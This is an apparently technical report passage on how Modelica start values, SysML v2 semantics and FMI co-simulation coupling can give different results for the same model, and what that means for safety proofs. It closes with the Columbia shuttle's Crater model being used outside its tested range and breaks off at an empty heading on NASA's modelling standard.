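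Modelica models usually supply a starting condition through a variable's "start" value. If the user marks the value as fixed, it becomes an equation that must hold at the start. Otherwise, as is the default for ordinary variables, it is only a suggestion. Under the Modelica specification, a tool may treat a suggested value as fixed, or remove a starting condition that is consistent with the rest, as long as it reports this in a diagnostic message. Two tools can therefore start the same model at different points and both comply with the specification.

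### The same text with different results

Chen, Huang and colleagues presented cases of this in *Model Disambiguation Technology in MWORKS.Sysplorer*, at the Modelica conference in September 2025. Most of these researchers work for the company that makes Sysplorer, a Modelica tool, and the paper presents a feature of that product. But most of their test models are small enough to check by hand.

One of them has only two equations:

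x + y = 1
dx/dt − dy/dt = 0.5

So x rises by 0.25 per second and y falls by 0.25, but nothing determines where they start. Dymola 2024x, a widely used commercial tool, starts at x = 1 and y = 0. If the user writes the first equation as y + x = 1, Dymola starts at x = 0 and y = 1, and every later value of x is lower by 1. This happens because Dymola picks y as the state in the first version and x in the second, then gives the state its default value of zero. In Sysplorer, just renaming y to u causes a similar switch.

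Another test is a cubic equation with the solutions 0.78, 1.57 and 3.14. Sysplorer finds x = 0.78. When the user rewrites part of the equation in terms of a second variable, y = x − 2, Sysplorer starts from a guess for y instead of x and finds x = 1.57. This makes sense if the starting guess is zero in both cases, since y = 0 corresponds to x = 2, which is closer to 1.57 than to the other solutions.

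Differences between tools can be just as large. Chen and colleagues drew a circuit with nine inductors, connected so that only four of the currents are independent. Sysplorer used the currents in inductors 6, 7, 8 and 9 as states, while the open-source tool OpenModelica used 1, 4, 5 and 8. The current in the first inductor started at 20 amperes in Sysplorer and at zero in OpenModelica.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these models are artificial, and they don't estimate how often the problem occurs in practice. But they also ran a load test from OpenIPSL, a published library of power-system models, and Sysplorer and OpenModelica gave completely inconsistent results, for example for a variable of one power line. They traced the disagreement to the choice of unknowns to guess. When they made Sysplorer use a specified set of unknowns, its results agreed with OpenModelica's, but this doesn't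 show that OpenModelica's answer was right.

Sysplorer's remedy is to simulate the model once and write the tool's choices back into the text. It marks the starting values as fixed, names the states, and records the guessed unknowns in annotations specific to Sysplorer. Other tools ignore those annotations but can use the rest, so they are more likely to produce the same result. However, this preserves whatever Sysplorer happened to choose. If the first inductor in the real circuit starts at 5 amperes, the repaired model will be wrong even if every tool produces the same result.

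### Two capacitors and a limit of 1.5 volts

Such a choice can decide whether a safety proof succeeds. Suppose an engineer connects two capacitors in parallel, with a resistor across them. The first has a suggested starting voltage of 1 V and the second has 2 V, and neither value is fixed. The safety specification is that the voltage never exceeds 1.5 V.

Let C₁ and C₂ be the capacitances, R the resistance and v the voltage. The connection forces the two voltages to be equal and the currents to sum to zero, which gives

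(C₁ + C₂) dv/dt = −v/R

The solution is v = v₀ e^(−t/(R(C₁ + C₂))), where v₀ is the starting voltage. The model contains two suggested values for v₀, but the tool can't use both because the capacitors always have the same voltage.

Suppose tool A keeps the first suggestion and tool B keeps the second. The voltage can only fall, so it is highest at the start. In tool A's equations it never exceeds 1 V, so the proof is trivial. In tool B's equations it starts at 2 V, which violates the specification. With capacitors of 1 millifarad each and a resistor of 1,000 ohms, tool B's voltage stays above 1.5 V for 2 × ln(2/1.5) ≈ 0.58 seconds.

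According to Chen and colleagues, the Modelica specification recommends that when suggested start values conflict, tools trust the one set closer to the top level of the model. The reasoning is that a user who sets a value for the whole circuit has thought about it more than whoever wrote the library component. In one of their tests, the suggested value is 1 in the component and 2 at the top level. Tools that follow the recommendation start at 2, but older versions may start at 1. The recommendation doesn't help with our capacitors if the engineer set both voltages at the same level.

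The OpenModelica developer Francesco Casella regards the choice of which start value to use for alias variables as crucial. In *Improve selection of start attributes for alias variables*, he explains that a user has often chosen one of the values carefully while the others are just defaults, and that the tool must not let a default override the user's value.

There is also a third possible answer. If someone charged the capacitors separately to 1 V and 2 V and then connected them, they would share their charge and settle at

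v₀ = (C₁ × 1 + C₂ × 2)/(C₁ + C₂)

With equal capacitances this voltage is 1.5 V, exactly at the limit, and if the second capacitance is twice the first, it is 1.67 V. Neither tool A nor tool B gives this answer, because the model describes capacitors that are already connected. The text doesn't determine which voltage is right, so the engineer has to say what happened before the start and set the voltage accordingly.

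### A clutch that changes the equations

The capacitors stay connected throughout the simulation, but a clutch connects two shafts partway through, which makes it harder to model. *The Mathematical Foundations of Physical Systems Modeling Languages* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Malandain, 2020) models an idealized clutch in Modelica. Two shafts with inertias 1 and 2 start at speeds of 1 and 1.5, and friction slows them slightly. The clutch engages after five seconds and releases two seconds later. It forces the shafts to turn at the same speed while engaged and passes no torque between them while released.

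By the time the clutch engages, the speeds are about 0.951 and 1.454. We can calculate what should happen next. The torques on the two shafts are always equal and opposite, so engaging the clutch doesn't change the total angular momentum. The common speed must therefore be

(1 × 0.951 + 2 × 1.454)/(1 + 2) ≈ 1.286

OpenModelica and Dymola both accepted the model, and both stopped at five seconds because of a division by zero. The error arose because they analyzed the structure of the equations only once. The model contains an equation equivalent to "if the clutch is engaged, the difference in speed is zero; otherwise, the torque is zero". Both tools were set up to solve this equation for the torque. That works while the clutch is released, but once it engages, the equation no longer contains the torque. Dymola's log records an attempt to divide the speed difference, about −0.503, by zero.

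If the shafts had been connected from the start, a tool would have differentiated the speed constraint to find the torque, as it does for two rigidly connected bodies. But the clutch needs this step only when the shafts are connected, and the method these tools use is proved correct only for models whose structure stays the same.

Mathematica, a general mathematics program, did produce a result, but it violated the conservation of angular momentum. Slightly different speeds before engagement also led to completely different speeds afterwards. Benveniste and colleagues think Mathematica probably treated the engagement as a new starting point, at which any common speed satisfies the equations. This is worse than a crash for anyone who wants to prove something, because the result looks usable.

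The usual workaround is to smooth the switch, so that the clutch engages gradually. This can work, but the right amount of smoothing depends on how fast the rest of the system moves. Benveniste and colleagues had the same problem with a model of a railway air brake, which ran with a smoothed valve from the standard library only after careful tuning. This undermines one of the main advantages of component models, because whoever writes a clutch or valve model can't tune it once for every machine that might use it.

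The number of modes adds to the difficulty. A machine with 20 independent clutches has about a million (2²⁰) combinations of engaged and released clutches, and the equations may have a different structure in each.

The same group has since published a better method. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Methods for handling mode changes in multimode DAE systems*, generate the equations for restarting a model after a change of mode. The idea is easy to follow for the clutch. Pretend that engagement takes a tiny time ε. The torque must be enormous to change the speeds that quickly, but torque times ε stays finite. Call this product P, and write ω₁ and ω₂ for the speeds before engagement and ω for the common speed afterwards. Friction has no time to act, so

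1 × (ω − ω₁) = P
2 × (ω − ω₂) = −P

These two equations have one solution, ω ≈ 1.286 and P ≈ 0.335. Conservation of angular momentum is not written into the model, but it follows from the equations.

Benveniste and colleagues demonstrate the method on a ball attached to a rope. The ball moves freely until the rope pulls tight, and the leading Modelica-type tools still crash at that moment. The method finds the correct values for restarting the simulation if the rope stays tight. It doesn't yet cover a ball that bounces back at once, because it requires each mode to last for some time. It also requires quantities that spike, such as the tension in the rope, to appear linearly in the equations.

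The method can also detect when a model doesn't fully determine the restart. In a variation of the example, an outside command switches the model to its tight-rope mode wherever the ball is. The equations then determine the ball's new position but not its new velocity, and the tool can report this before the simulation begins. That would be very valuable for a safety proof, which should not depend on an arbitrary velocity supplied by the solver.

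But there is still no general mathematical definition of what counts as a solution when a model of this kind changes mode. Definitions exist only for particular areas, such as mechanical contact. Elsewhere, if two tools restart a model differently, there may be no agreed standard for deciding whether either is wrong.

### Attempts to make Modelica precise

People have wanted an exact definition of Modelica since its early years. Linköping University's *Modelica language design* page lists a formal semantics among its goals and cites a 1998 master's thesis by David Kågedal that provides a partial one and was the basis for generating a compiler. But in *Meta-Languages and Semantics for Equation-Based Modeling and Simulation* (2010), Broman still described the definitions of languages like Modelica as informal and hard to interpret unambiguously.

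Broman started again with a much smaller language, the Modeling Kernel Language. Its core is formally defined, and its libraries provide features that Modelica builds into the language. Broman proved that the core is type-safe, which means roughly that a program that passes the type checks won't, say, use a number as if it were a circuit. Type safety doesn't guarantee that a circuit's equations have a solution, or only one. Broman left models that change structure for future work, and the language remained a research project.

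In aviation, precision is needed for a more practical reason: flight software must be certified, and the tests for it have to come from a specification. *Towards a Formalized Modelica Subset* (Satabin, Colaço et al., 2015) gives a short program in which a name could refer to either an integer type or a real-number type, depending on how one reads the Modelica specification. All the tools the paper considers interpret the name the same way, but that isn't enough for a certification authority, because the reference is the specification.

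Satabin and colleagues therefore defined a subset of Modelica for control software. It excludes features that are hard to reason about, such as replacing one component with another in an inherited model. Their formal rules cover what a compiler can check without running the program, and the paper works out one part in detail, how to find the definition that a name refers to. They left out continuous time, partly because so much of its behavior depends on the solver. This is reasonable for a controller, but it omits the physics, which a world model needs most.

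Base Modelica, proposed by Kurzbach and colleagues, is a simple language for flat equations. It keeps a model's physics but removes the complicated ways of organizing it. It sits between the part of a tool that translates the model's text and the part that solves the equations. Tools have long been able to print flat equations, but each uses its own format, which can change between versions. A common format would let people compare two tools' translations directly and see where they differ.

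Base Modelica also makes starting conditions more explicit. A fixed starting value becomes an ordinary equation, and a suggested one becomes a "guess" with a stated priority. For our capacitors, the flat text could show that the 2 V guess has priority over the 1 V guess. But Kurzbach and colleagues say that the language does not determine which guesses are used, or how, because that requires further analysis of the equations. So even in Base Modelica, if the two guesses had equal priority, the capacitors could start at 1 V in one tool and 2 V in another.

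It wouldn't fix the clutch model either. That model is already almost flat, so its problematic equation would pass into Base Modelica nearly unchanged.

Progress toward adoption has been slow. Representatives of four tool vendors had agreed on a first design by 2023. OpenModelica can now export the format and, according to its *Flattening models to BaseModelica*, can translate virtually all models that fully comply with the specification. A Julia program can import the format, but the program's announcement, JuliaCon's *BaseModelica.jl* (2026), still calls Base Modelica "an unfinished and evolving standard". The Modelica Association's *Release of Modelica Specification 3.7* does not include it among the highlights, and the table of contents of the association's *Modelica® Language Specification* (2026), a July draft of version 3.8, lists no chapter on it.

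### SysML v2 and its kernel language

SysML, the language for describing a system's structure and requirements, began with diagrams rather than equations. The first version, from 2007, extended UML, a notation for designing software whose definition relies heavily on prose. SysML v2 replaces UML with a new foundation, the Kernel Modeling Language (KerML). Kurzbach and colleagues liken this change to their own plan, since both put a small language underneath a richer one.

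The core of KerML has a meaning in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not". A type stands for a set of things, and a feature stands for a relation between things. Suppose an engineer declares that every car has four wheels and that a sports car is a kind of car. The second declaration means

∀x (SportsCar(x) → Car(x))

so every sports car has four wheels. If another engineer on the project gives sports cars exactly three wheels, then nothing can be a sports car, and a program can in principle detect the contradiction. The designers define many of the other concepts, such as actions and parts, in libraries written in the language itself, so these also have a meaning that goes back to the core.

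Logic also differs from a Modelica tool in how it handles missing information. If a model states only that two capacitors have equal voltages, its logical meaning includes every starting voltage they could share, whereas a Modelica tool may fill in zero when the engineer gives no value.

Much of a typical SysML model nevertheless remains informal. An engineer can write a requirement as a formula, such as "mass ≤ 1,500 kg", or as an English sentence, but the logic doesn't define what the sentence means. SysML v2 also lets engineers state equations but doesn't provide a way to solve them, so they connect the model to a simulation tool, which may be a Modelica tool that sets starting values by its own rules.

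SysML v2 took more than seven years to agree on. The Object Management Group, the industry consortium responsible for SysML, asked for proposals in December 2017, published a first beta version in 2023 and adopted the language in 2025. The work also covered the notation and the interfaces between tools, so we can't attribute all of that time to the semantics. Still, the timeline is a sobering precedent for ARIA's plan to define languages for a far wider range of models within a programme that ends in 2027.

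### What a language for world models would have to fix

A world-model language needs to give each model one meaning, but that meaning can be a set of possible behaviors. If the engineer doesn't know the capacitors' starting voltage, they can specify a range in the model, such as 1 V to 2 V. This is called nondeterminism, and the verifier has to consider every voltage in the range. It will correctly fail to prove the limit of 1.5 V, but it will be able to prove a limit of 2 V.

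The two non-binding suggestions also leave the voltage open, but each tool picks one value and proceeds as if the model had specified it. A verifier that takes its equations from tool A will prove the 1.5 V limit and never check 2 V. The language should therefore require tools either to treat anything the text leaves open as nondeterministic or to reject the model. Modelica's freedom to fill gaps is convenient for an engineer who looks at the resulting curves and notices when one starts in the wrong place, but a proof checker won't detect that error.

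We also have to trust the software that translates a model's text into equations. Dalrymple and colleagues want a certificate checker of perhaps a few hundred lines, but such a checker starts from equations, whereas people write and review component models. Kurzbach and colleagues report the OpenModelica project's estimate that the part of a Modelica tool that produces flat equations takes about seven person-years to develop. If that part drops an equation, the checker may accept a valid proof about the wrong model.

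The translator could get around this by producing a certificate of its own, showing that the flat equations follow from the text. That would be better than having people review the flat equations, because they can't realistically read a hundred thousand of them. The certificate requires a formal definition of the language, since a program can't check a translation against 300 pages of prose. The same definition would be useful when an AI system writes the model, or when engineers exchange compiled models that have one tool's choices built in.

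Even a perfect definition would not guarantee that the model is accurate, as with the forgotten computer in the heated room. If the engineer sets the capacitors' starting voltage to 1 V, every tool will give the same 1.5 V limit, even if a technician has charged the real capacitors to 2 V.

The clutch shows a subtler version of this problem. With the right restart rule, the ideal model predicts a common speed of 1.286, and a real clutch that engages quickly should come close to it. But suppose the safety specification limits the torque on the shaft. Engagement transfers about 0.335 newton-meter-seconds of angular momentum. If this takes a tenth of a second, the average torque is about 3.4 newton-meters, and if it takes a hundredth of a second, it is about 34. The ideal clutch engages instantly, so its torque has no finite value. The model has a precise meaning and predicts speed well, but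 to estimate the torque, engineers would have to measure how long a real clutch takes to engage.

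## The Functional Mock-up Interface: how the coupling method changes the result

A carmaker that wants to simulate a whole car needs models of the brakes, engine and battery, often from different suppliers. The suppliers use different simulation tools and don't want to give away the know-how in their equations. The Modelica Association's *10 Years of FMI* (2018) gives both problems as reasons for the Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI), a free standard for exchanging models as ready-to-run programs. The association's *The leading standard to exchange dynamic simulation models* reports that more than 280 tools support FMI. In it, Bosch calls FMI its preferred format for exchanging system models with partners.

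A compiled model includes choices made by the tool that compiled it, such as how to fill in missing starting conditions. When an engineer connects several compiled models, the result also depends on how often they exchange values and in what order.

### What the file reveals and hides

Models are exchanged as ZIP files called Functional Mock-up Units, or FMUs. Under the Modelica Association's *Functional Mock-up Interface Specification*, an FMU contains the model as compiled code, C source code or both, and a description of the variables the supplier exposes. The description also lists which variables depend on which others and which optional functions the FMU supports.

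One example in the specification is a rotating body with a spring and a damper. The description lists the body's inertia, torque, angle and speed, with their units, but not the spring's stiffness or the damper's strength. It also contains no equation of motion.

FMI lets suppliers export a model, called a Functional Mock-up Unit (FMU), with or without a solver. In model exchange, the FMU calculates rates of change and the receiving tool's solver integrates them, so one solver can handle all the parts together. In co-simulation, each FMU includes its own solver, and the parts exchange values only at set times. Co-simulation hides more of the model's internals and is easier for the receiver to set up.

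Gil, Baş and colleagues (2025) point out in *FMI-Based Distributed Co-Simulation with Enhanced Security and Intellectual Property Safeguards* that someone who runs a supplier's compiled program can extract its algorithms from the computer's memory. In their alternative, the model stays on the supplier's machine, and the customer gets an empty FMU that only passes messages. They tried this on a model of a wind turbine test bench, with three parts that exchanged values every 0.1 seconds. Simulating 50 seconds took 3.2 seconds over a wired local network, but 94 seconds when the messages went from a company network to a public server. The results were the same. But shorter steps require more messages, so this arrangement gives engineers a reason to choose longer ones.

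### One step at a time

A coordinating program runs the co-simulation. In the simplest version, it repeats these steps:

1. Read the current outputs of every part.
2. Pass them to the parts that need them as inputs.
3. Tell every part to advance by a time H. Each part uses its own solver and holds its inputs constant until the step ends.

FMI specifies the functions that the coordinator calls, but leaves the coordinating algorithm to whoever connects the parts.

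Suppose two parts have the equations

x₁′ = −x₁ − 3x₂
x₂′ = −x₂ + 3x₁

where the prime means rate of change. If we solve them as one system, the point (x₁, x₂) spirals in toward zero. Its distance from zero, √(x₁² + x₂²), shrinks as e^(−t), so a point that starts at distance 1 is at distance 0.05 after three seconds.

Now put each equation in its own FMU. During a step, part 1 treats x₂ as a constant and part 2 treats x₁ as a constant. Each can then solve its own equation exactly, which gives

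x₁(t + H) = e^(−H) x₁(t) − 3(1 − e^(−H)) x₂(t)
x₂(t + H) = e^(−H) x₂(t) + 3(1 − e^(−H)) x₁(t)

If we square both lines and add them, the mixed terms cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the distance from zero by

√(e^(−2H) + 9(1 − e^(−H))²)

With a = e^(−H), this exceeds 1 when a² + 9(1 − a)² > 1, which simplifies to 9(1 − a) > 1 + a, or a < 0.8. So the simulated distance grows whenever H is above ln 1.25, about 0.223 seconds.

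| Step H (seconds) | Factor per step | Distance after 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One system, solved exactly | – | 0.050 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.057 |
| 0.1 | 0.949 | 0.207 |
| 0.2 | 0.983 | 0.772 |
| 0.3 | 1.074 | 2.04 |

The whole error comes from holding the inputs constant during the step. If the system starts at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, x₂ rises during the first 0.3 seconds and should pull x₁ down. But part 1 keeps using x₂ = 0, so it finishes the step at x₁ = 0.741 instead of the correct 0.461.

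An engineer would probably notice the growth at H = 0.3. The error at H = 0.2 is harder to notice because the curve still settles as expected, only far too slowly. The distance after three seconds is 15 times too large, but an engineer couldn't tell that from the curve alone.

Stronger coupling requires shorter steps. If we replace both 3s with 10s, the longest stable step drops from 0.223 to 0.02 seconds. *Error estimation and step size control with minimal subsystem interfaces* (2024) describes tightly coupled systems as a weak point of co-simulation. In theory, parts need to exchange values only slightly more than twice per cycle of the fastest signal between them, but in practice they usually need to exchange them much more often. Our example completes a cycle in about 2.1 seconds, so the theoretical minimum is roughly one exchange per second. If inputs are held constant between exchanges,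 the simulation needs more than four exchanges per second just to be stable, and about 90 per second to get the rate of decay right to within 5%.

### The same parts in a different order

The coordinator can also run the parts in turn. Part 1 advances first, and part 2 then uses the new value of x₁. With H = 0.3, the distance after three seconds is then about 0.048, close to the exact 0.050, whereas advancing both parts at once gave 2.04. Running the parts in turn stays stable up to a step of ln 2, about 0.69 seconds.

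But somebody must choose which part runs first. After one step of 0.3 seconds from (1, 0), the state is (0.741, 0.576) if part 1 runs first and (0.136, 0.778) if part 2 does. The exact answer is (0.461, 0.580). If the coordinator runs the parts in alphabetical order, renaming a part can change the result.

*Determinate composition of FMUs for co-simulation* (Broman, Brooks and colleagues, 2013) shows how to prevent this. A composition is determinate if its result doesn't depend on arbitrary details such as the names of the parts. This requires that no output depend on itself within a single instant. Suppose one part computes y = 1 − 2u and another passes y back as u. The only consistent answer is y = 1/3, but a coordinator that starts from zero and passes values around gets 1, −1, 3, −5 and so on, so the result depends on when it stops. To rule out such loops, the coordinator needs information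 about which outputs react immediately to which inputs. Our two parts have no such loop, because each output is a stored state that takes time to change.

The parts must also advance by the same amount of simulated time at each step. One part may have to stop early, for instance because a valve has closed, after another has already completed the step. The parts that went too far must then return to a saved state, unless every part can report in advance how large a step it can take. The coordinator can handle one part that can do neither by running it last and matching the others to the point where it stops.

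In *Behavioural Models for FMI Co-simulations* (2016), Cavalcanti, Woodcock and Amálio built a formal model of FMI and used a model checker to show that coordinating algorithms terminate and are determinate. They added a function that returns an FMU's largest step, because the standard lacked one. They also found that the standard's sample algorithm is invalid because it implicitly assumes that no FMU ever has a fatal error.

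Determinacy is worth having, but it doesn't make a result accurate. Advancing both parts at once with H = 0.3 is determinate, but it produces the same false instability on every computer.

### Shorter steps can make things worse

The usual remedy for coupling errors is a shorter step, and many coordinators shorten it automatically when something changes quickly. Nicolai, Paepcke and Hirsch (2019) consider this adjustment necessary for reliable and efficient results, particularly in automated tools. But Kyllingstad (2025), in *Co-simulation errors due to step size changes*, shows that changing the step can itself introduce an error.

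Kyllingstad's example is a weight on a spring with a damper, split into one part that models the weight and another that models the spring and damper. The parts exchange velocity and force, and each tracks the weight's position separately. The spring part receives the velocity only at the end of each step, so its position drifts from the true one by about half the step size times the change in velocity. With a constant step size, this drift cancels out because a weight that speeds up from rest eventually slows down by the same amount.

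If the step is 0.1 while the velocity goes from 0 to −0.2, and the step is then reduced to 0.01, the first phase produces a drift of 0.01 and the second cancels only 0.001 of it. The two parts' values for the weight's position then differ permanently by 0.009, whereas they would have ended up equal with a step of 0.1 throughout. From a different starting velocity, the variable step does better than the fixed one, so neither is always safer.

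The same thing happens with two tanks connected by a pipe. If one tank's model subtracts slightly more or less fluid than the other's adds, the simulation gains or loses fluid. This error matters if the safety specification is that a tank never overflows. The standard fixes are to have the models also exchange rates of change, or to have them share a single record of the position or volume. But the supplier has to build in support for either fix before sealing the FMU.

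### What happened when vendors checked each other's FMUs

*Improving Interoperability of FMI-supporting Tools with Reference FMUs* (Bertsch, Mukbil and Junghanns, 2017) describes a cross-check that the FMI project ran for several years. The vendor of one tool uploaded FMUs with reference results, and vendors of other tools ran them and reported whether they got the same curves. Bertsch and colleagues think this significantly improved the quality of the tools. But the vendors chose which FMUs to submit, and when a run failed, it was often unclear which tool was at fault.

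According to a 2020 OpenModelica log, a development version of the project's co-simulation program, built for Windows and run on Linux, attempted 229 cross-check FMUs. It simulated 91 of them and passed the results check on 41. The unusual setup may account for many of the failures, so these counts are not an estimate of how often FMUs fail in ordinary use.

Gomes, Franceschini and colleagues tested the FMUs more systematically in *Application of Model-Based Testing to Dynamic Evaluation of Functional Mockup Units* (2020). They took 169 from the cross-check collection and gave each one 1,000 random sequences of commands that the standard allows, such as setting a value, advancing, or resetting. Only 77 passed every test, while 55 failed at least one and 37 crashed the whole process, mostly on a reset. Some failures were subtle, such as an error in one running copy of an FMU affecting other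 copies of the same model.

The descriptions that coordinators depend on were unreliable too. Gomes and colleagues cite an earlier check of 692 FMUs, which found that about 17% broke the rules for listing initial unknowns and about 18% had inconsistent information about rates of change. They also cite a survey in which users ranked unclear information about what each tool supports as the second largest barrier to adopting FMI, and poor documentation as the third.

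These figures are several years old, and the standard has had a major revision since. According to *FMI User meeting* (Bertsch and Sommer, 2023), the project had by 2023 replaced the cross-check with compatibility information from vendors. The project also recommends several programs for validating FMUs. But even a perfect cross-check score would not have been evidence that FMUs give correct results when coupled. Both FMUs in our example would reproduce their reference curves exactly when run alone, but produce a false instability when connected.

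### Solvers that return guaranteed bounds

The solver inside an FMU adds its own errors, which can hide a real instability. Suppose we change −x₁ and −x₂ in the example to +0.1x₁ and +0.1x₂. The distance from zero now grows by about 10% per second. Backward Euler is a simple and popular method that uses the rate of change at the end of each step. With a step of 0.1 seconds, and both equations solved together, it makes the distance shrink by 29% per second. For a safety argument, missing an instability is worse than a false alarm. Better solvers estimate their error and adjust the step, but these estimates don't guarantee a limit on the error.

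Validated integration calculates a range that is guaranteed to contain the exact solution. Take the equation x′ = −x with x = 1 at the start and a step of 0.1. We guess that x stays between 0.9 and 1 during the step. If so, it falls at a rate of at most 1, and so by at most 0.1, which confirms the guess. By Taylor's theorem, the value at the end of the step is

1 − 0.1 + (0.1²/2) × x″

where x″, the second derivative, is taken at some moment during the step. For this equation x″ = x, which lies between 0.9 and 1, so the answer lies between 0.9045 and 0.9050. The exact value is 0.9048. The program also rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so that the computer's own rounding can't spoil the guarantee. The next step starts from the whole range, and the method can handle an uncertain starting value or parameter in the same way.

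With several variables, the ranges form a box, and the box can grow even when the real system settles down. In our original two-part example, the set of solutions rotates as it shrinks. A rotated square doesn't fit into an upright square of the same size, so the program needs a bigger one. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the box widens by about 13% per step and is 41 times as wide after three seconds, although the exact set of solutions has shrunk to a twentieth of its original width. Shorter steps make this worse because the program draws a new box more often. Better methods let the box rotate with the solutions or use more flexible shapes, but they need more computation.

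This limits the size of system that validated integration can handle. As a rough guide, examples with nonlinear equations usually have between two and a few dozen variables, while methods for linear equations can handle hundreds or thousands. Ordinary solvers can handle a hundred thousand equations, although many of them are simple equalities that the tool eliminates. Still, a detailed model of a car or a power grid is usually far too large for validated integration unless somebody simplifies it first.

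Validated integration also needs the equations. To confirm the guess above, we had to know how fast x can change anywhere between 0.9 and 1. An ordinary FMU calculates values for one state at a time, and however many states we check, the results can't guarantee a limit on the values at the states in between.

### What a safety proof has to trust

A proof that our two-part system is stable needs no solver at all. Let V = x₁² + x₂², the squared distance from zero. Then

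V′ = 2x₁(−x₁ − 3x₂) + 2x₂(−x₂ + 3x₁) = −2V

so the distance can never grow. The formula for V is a certificate, and a small program can check the algebra. How much else we have to trust depends on the kind of evidence:

| Evidence | What it covers | What we have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate such as V | Every starting point | The checker, its hardware, and the translation of the model's text into equations |
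| Validated integration | Every starting point in a chosen box, for a limited time | The same translation, plus the integration program, its compiler and its hardware |
| Co-simulation runs | Only the runs performed | Every supplier's translator, compiler and solver, the FMU descriptions, the coordinator and its choice of step |

All three also depend on whether the model matches the real system, which only validation can address.

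Engineers already use the last kind of evidence for safety. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ship systems and uses FMI extensively, with compiled models whose algorithms the user cannot see. Co-simulation is a reasonable way to look for dangerous behavior in such systems, since engineers can use a run that goes wrong to decide where to investigate, but it is a poor basis for proving that no dangerous behavior exists.

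If a world model consisted only of sealed FMUs, it would also be unclear what a proof was about, because no one would have the equations of the whole system. The only complete description would be the running program, including the coordinator and the step H. With H = 0.3, that program is unstable even though our original system is stable, so a correct proof about the program would show instability.

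Testing a sealed part more thoroughly doesn't solve this. A part with one input that can take 100 values has 10²⁰ possible input sequences over ten steps. At a million sequences per second, trying them all would take about three million years. A brake model's behavior might change only after the hundredth hard stop, and a tire model the supplier fitted to dry roads will still produce a plausible number for ice. The description can give a minimum and maximum for a variable, but these aren't evidence that the model is accurate between them.

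A supplier could make a part easier to audit without publishing its equations. For part 2, it could guarantee the inequality

(x₂²)′ ≤ −2x₂² + 6x₁x₂

If the supplier of part 1 guarantees that (x₁²)′ is at most −2x₁² − 6x₁x₂, the mixed terms cancel when we add the two bounds, and the whole system is stable. This is a simple case of assume-guarantee reasoning. Both suppliers could keep secret how their parts meet these bounds. But the customer would need either a proof to check, which may reveal the equations, or an independent auditor who has seen them. Someone would also have to show that the compiled FMU follows the equations in the proof, which the customer can't do from the outside.

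## The Columbia accident: a model used outside its tested range

A sealed FMU hides its equations, so a customer can't see where it stops being accurate. But publishing the equations doesn't solve that problem. In January 2003, engineers assessed damage to the Space Shuttle Columbia using a one-line model far outside the range its developers had tested.

About 80 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, and its crew of seven died.

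### What Crater computed

Tiles on the underside of the wing and reinforced carbon-carbon panels along its leading edge protected it from the heat of re-entry. On the weekend after the launch, Boeing analysts estimated from video that the foam measured either 20 × 20 × 2 inches or 20 × 16 × 6 inches, and that it hit the wing at about 750 feet per second. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, later found these estimates remarkably accurate.

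The analysts then used a model called Crater to predict how deeply the foam would penetrate a tile:

p = 0.0195 (L/d)^0.45 d ρ^0.27 (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) ρₜ^(1/6))

Here p is the depth, and L, d and ρ are the length, diameter and density of the debris. V is the debris's speed perpendicular to the surface, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. S and ρₜ are the tile's strength and density. The number 0.0195 comes from experiments.

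Engineers devised the equation in 1966 for micrometeoroids and adapted it to shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985. They normally used it for small debris, mostly ice from the tank. Testers fired pieces of at most 3 cubic inches at single tiles, although the shuttle's tiles sit in groups. Nobody tested larger debris because nobody believed it could hit the shuttle. That belief was out of date by 2003, because on an earlier mission, STS-112, a piece of foam measuring about 4 × 5 × 12 inches had dented a cover on one of the boosters. The foam had about 80 times the volume of the largest test piece.

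The Board compared Crater's limits with the Columbia debris:

| Quantity | Tested or validated range | Columbia debris |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter d | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 |
| Speed | up to 810 feet per second | about 700 |

The volume was 400 times that of the largest test piece. The analysts believed at the time that it was 640 times.

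At the same speed and density, the formula predicts that a cylinder 6 inches across and 20 inches long will penetrate about 11 times as deep as a test cylinder 3/8 inch across and 3 inches long. Nothing in the formula's output shows that only the smaller cylinder's depth is supported by tests.

### Two alarming predictions

Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick, which would have exposed the aluminum underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this because Crater had predicted deeper damage than occurred in the tests with small pieces, and because the equation left out the denser and much stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. They concluded that the foam had not gone through the tile.

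For the leading edge they used a similar algorithm, which other engineers had calibrated in 1984 with small cylinders of ice. It predicted that debris would penetrate a panel at any angle above 15 degrees. Only one of the foam paths they considered hit the leading edge, at 21 degrees. Foam is less dense than ice, so they judged that it would not penetrate a panel at angles up to 21 degrees. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but no one did any other analysis of the panels.

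On January 24, the team told Don McCormack, the manager of the Mission Evaluation Room, that the debris was hundreds of times larger than anything in Boeing's data. An hour later, McCormack summarized the work for the senior mission managers. He mentioned uncertainty about the debris's size, angle and point of impact, but not that Crater had been used far outside its tested range. He reported that the analysis showed no burn-through and no "safety of flight" issue.

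### The model's error and the error in using it

The engineers may well have been right about how Crater erred on the tiles. The Washington Times (2003) reported in May that the first foam tests after the accident had done little damage to tiles. But in a July test, the journalist Warwick reported, a piece of foam punched a large hole in a carbon leading-edge panel, and the damage surprised the testers. The Board found that the foam critically damaged the leading edge and that Crater and NASA's other tools were inadequate for evaluating such damage, according to the findings published by Spaceflight Now.

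One of the two alarming predictions from outside the tested range was probably too pessimistic, and the other was right. Crater was flawed because it left out the dense layer, but the team also misused it by assuming that a pattern from the tests would continue far beyond them. Engineers called Crater "conservative", the experimental counterpart of a sound overapproximation. The tests supported that label only for small debris, but the team used it to dismiss a result for large debris.

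The team knew it needed more information and wanted pictures of the wing in orbit. Engineers and managers made three requests for images, but the shuttle's managers declined to pursue them. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the engineers had to show that the pictures were "mandatory", which they could hardly do without already knowing about the damage. A scheme for guaranteed-safe AI reverses this burden, because a missing proof of safety counts against an action.

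### NASA's standard for models

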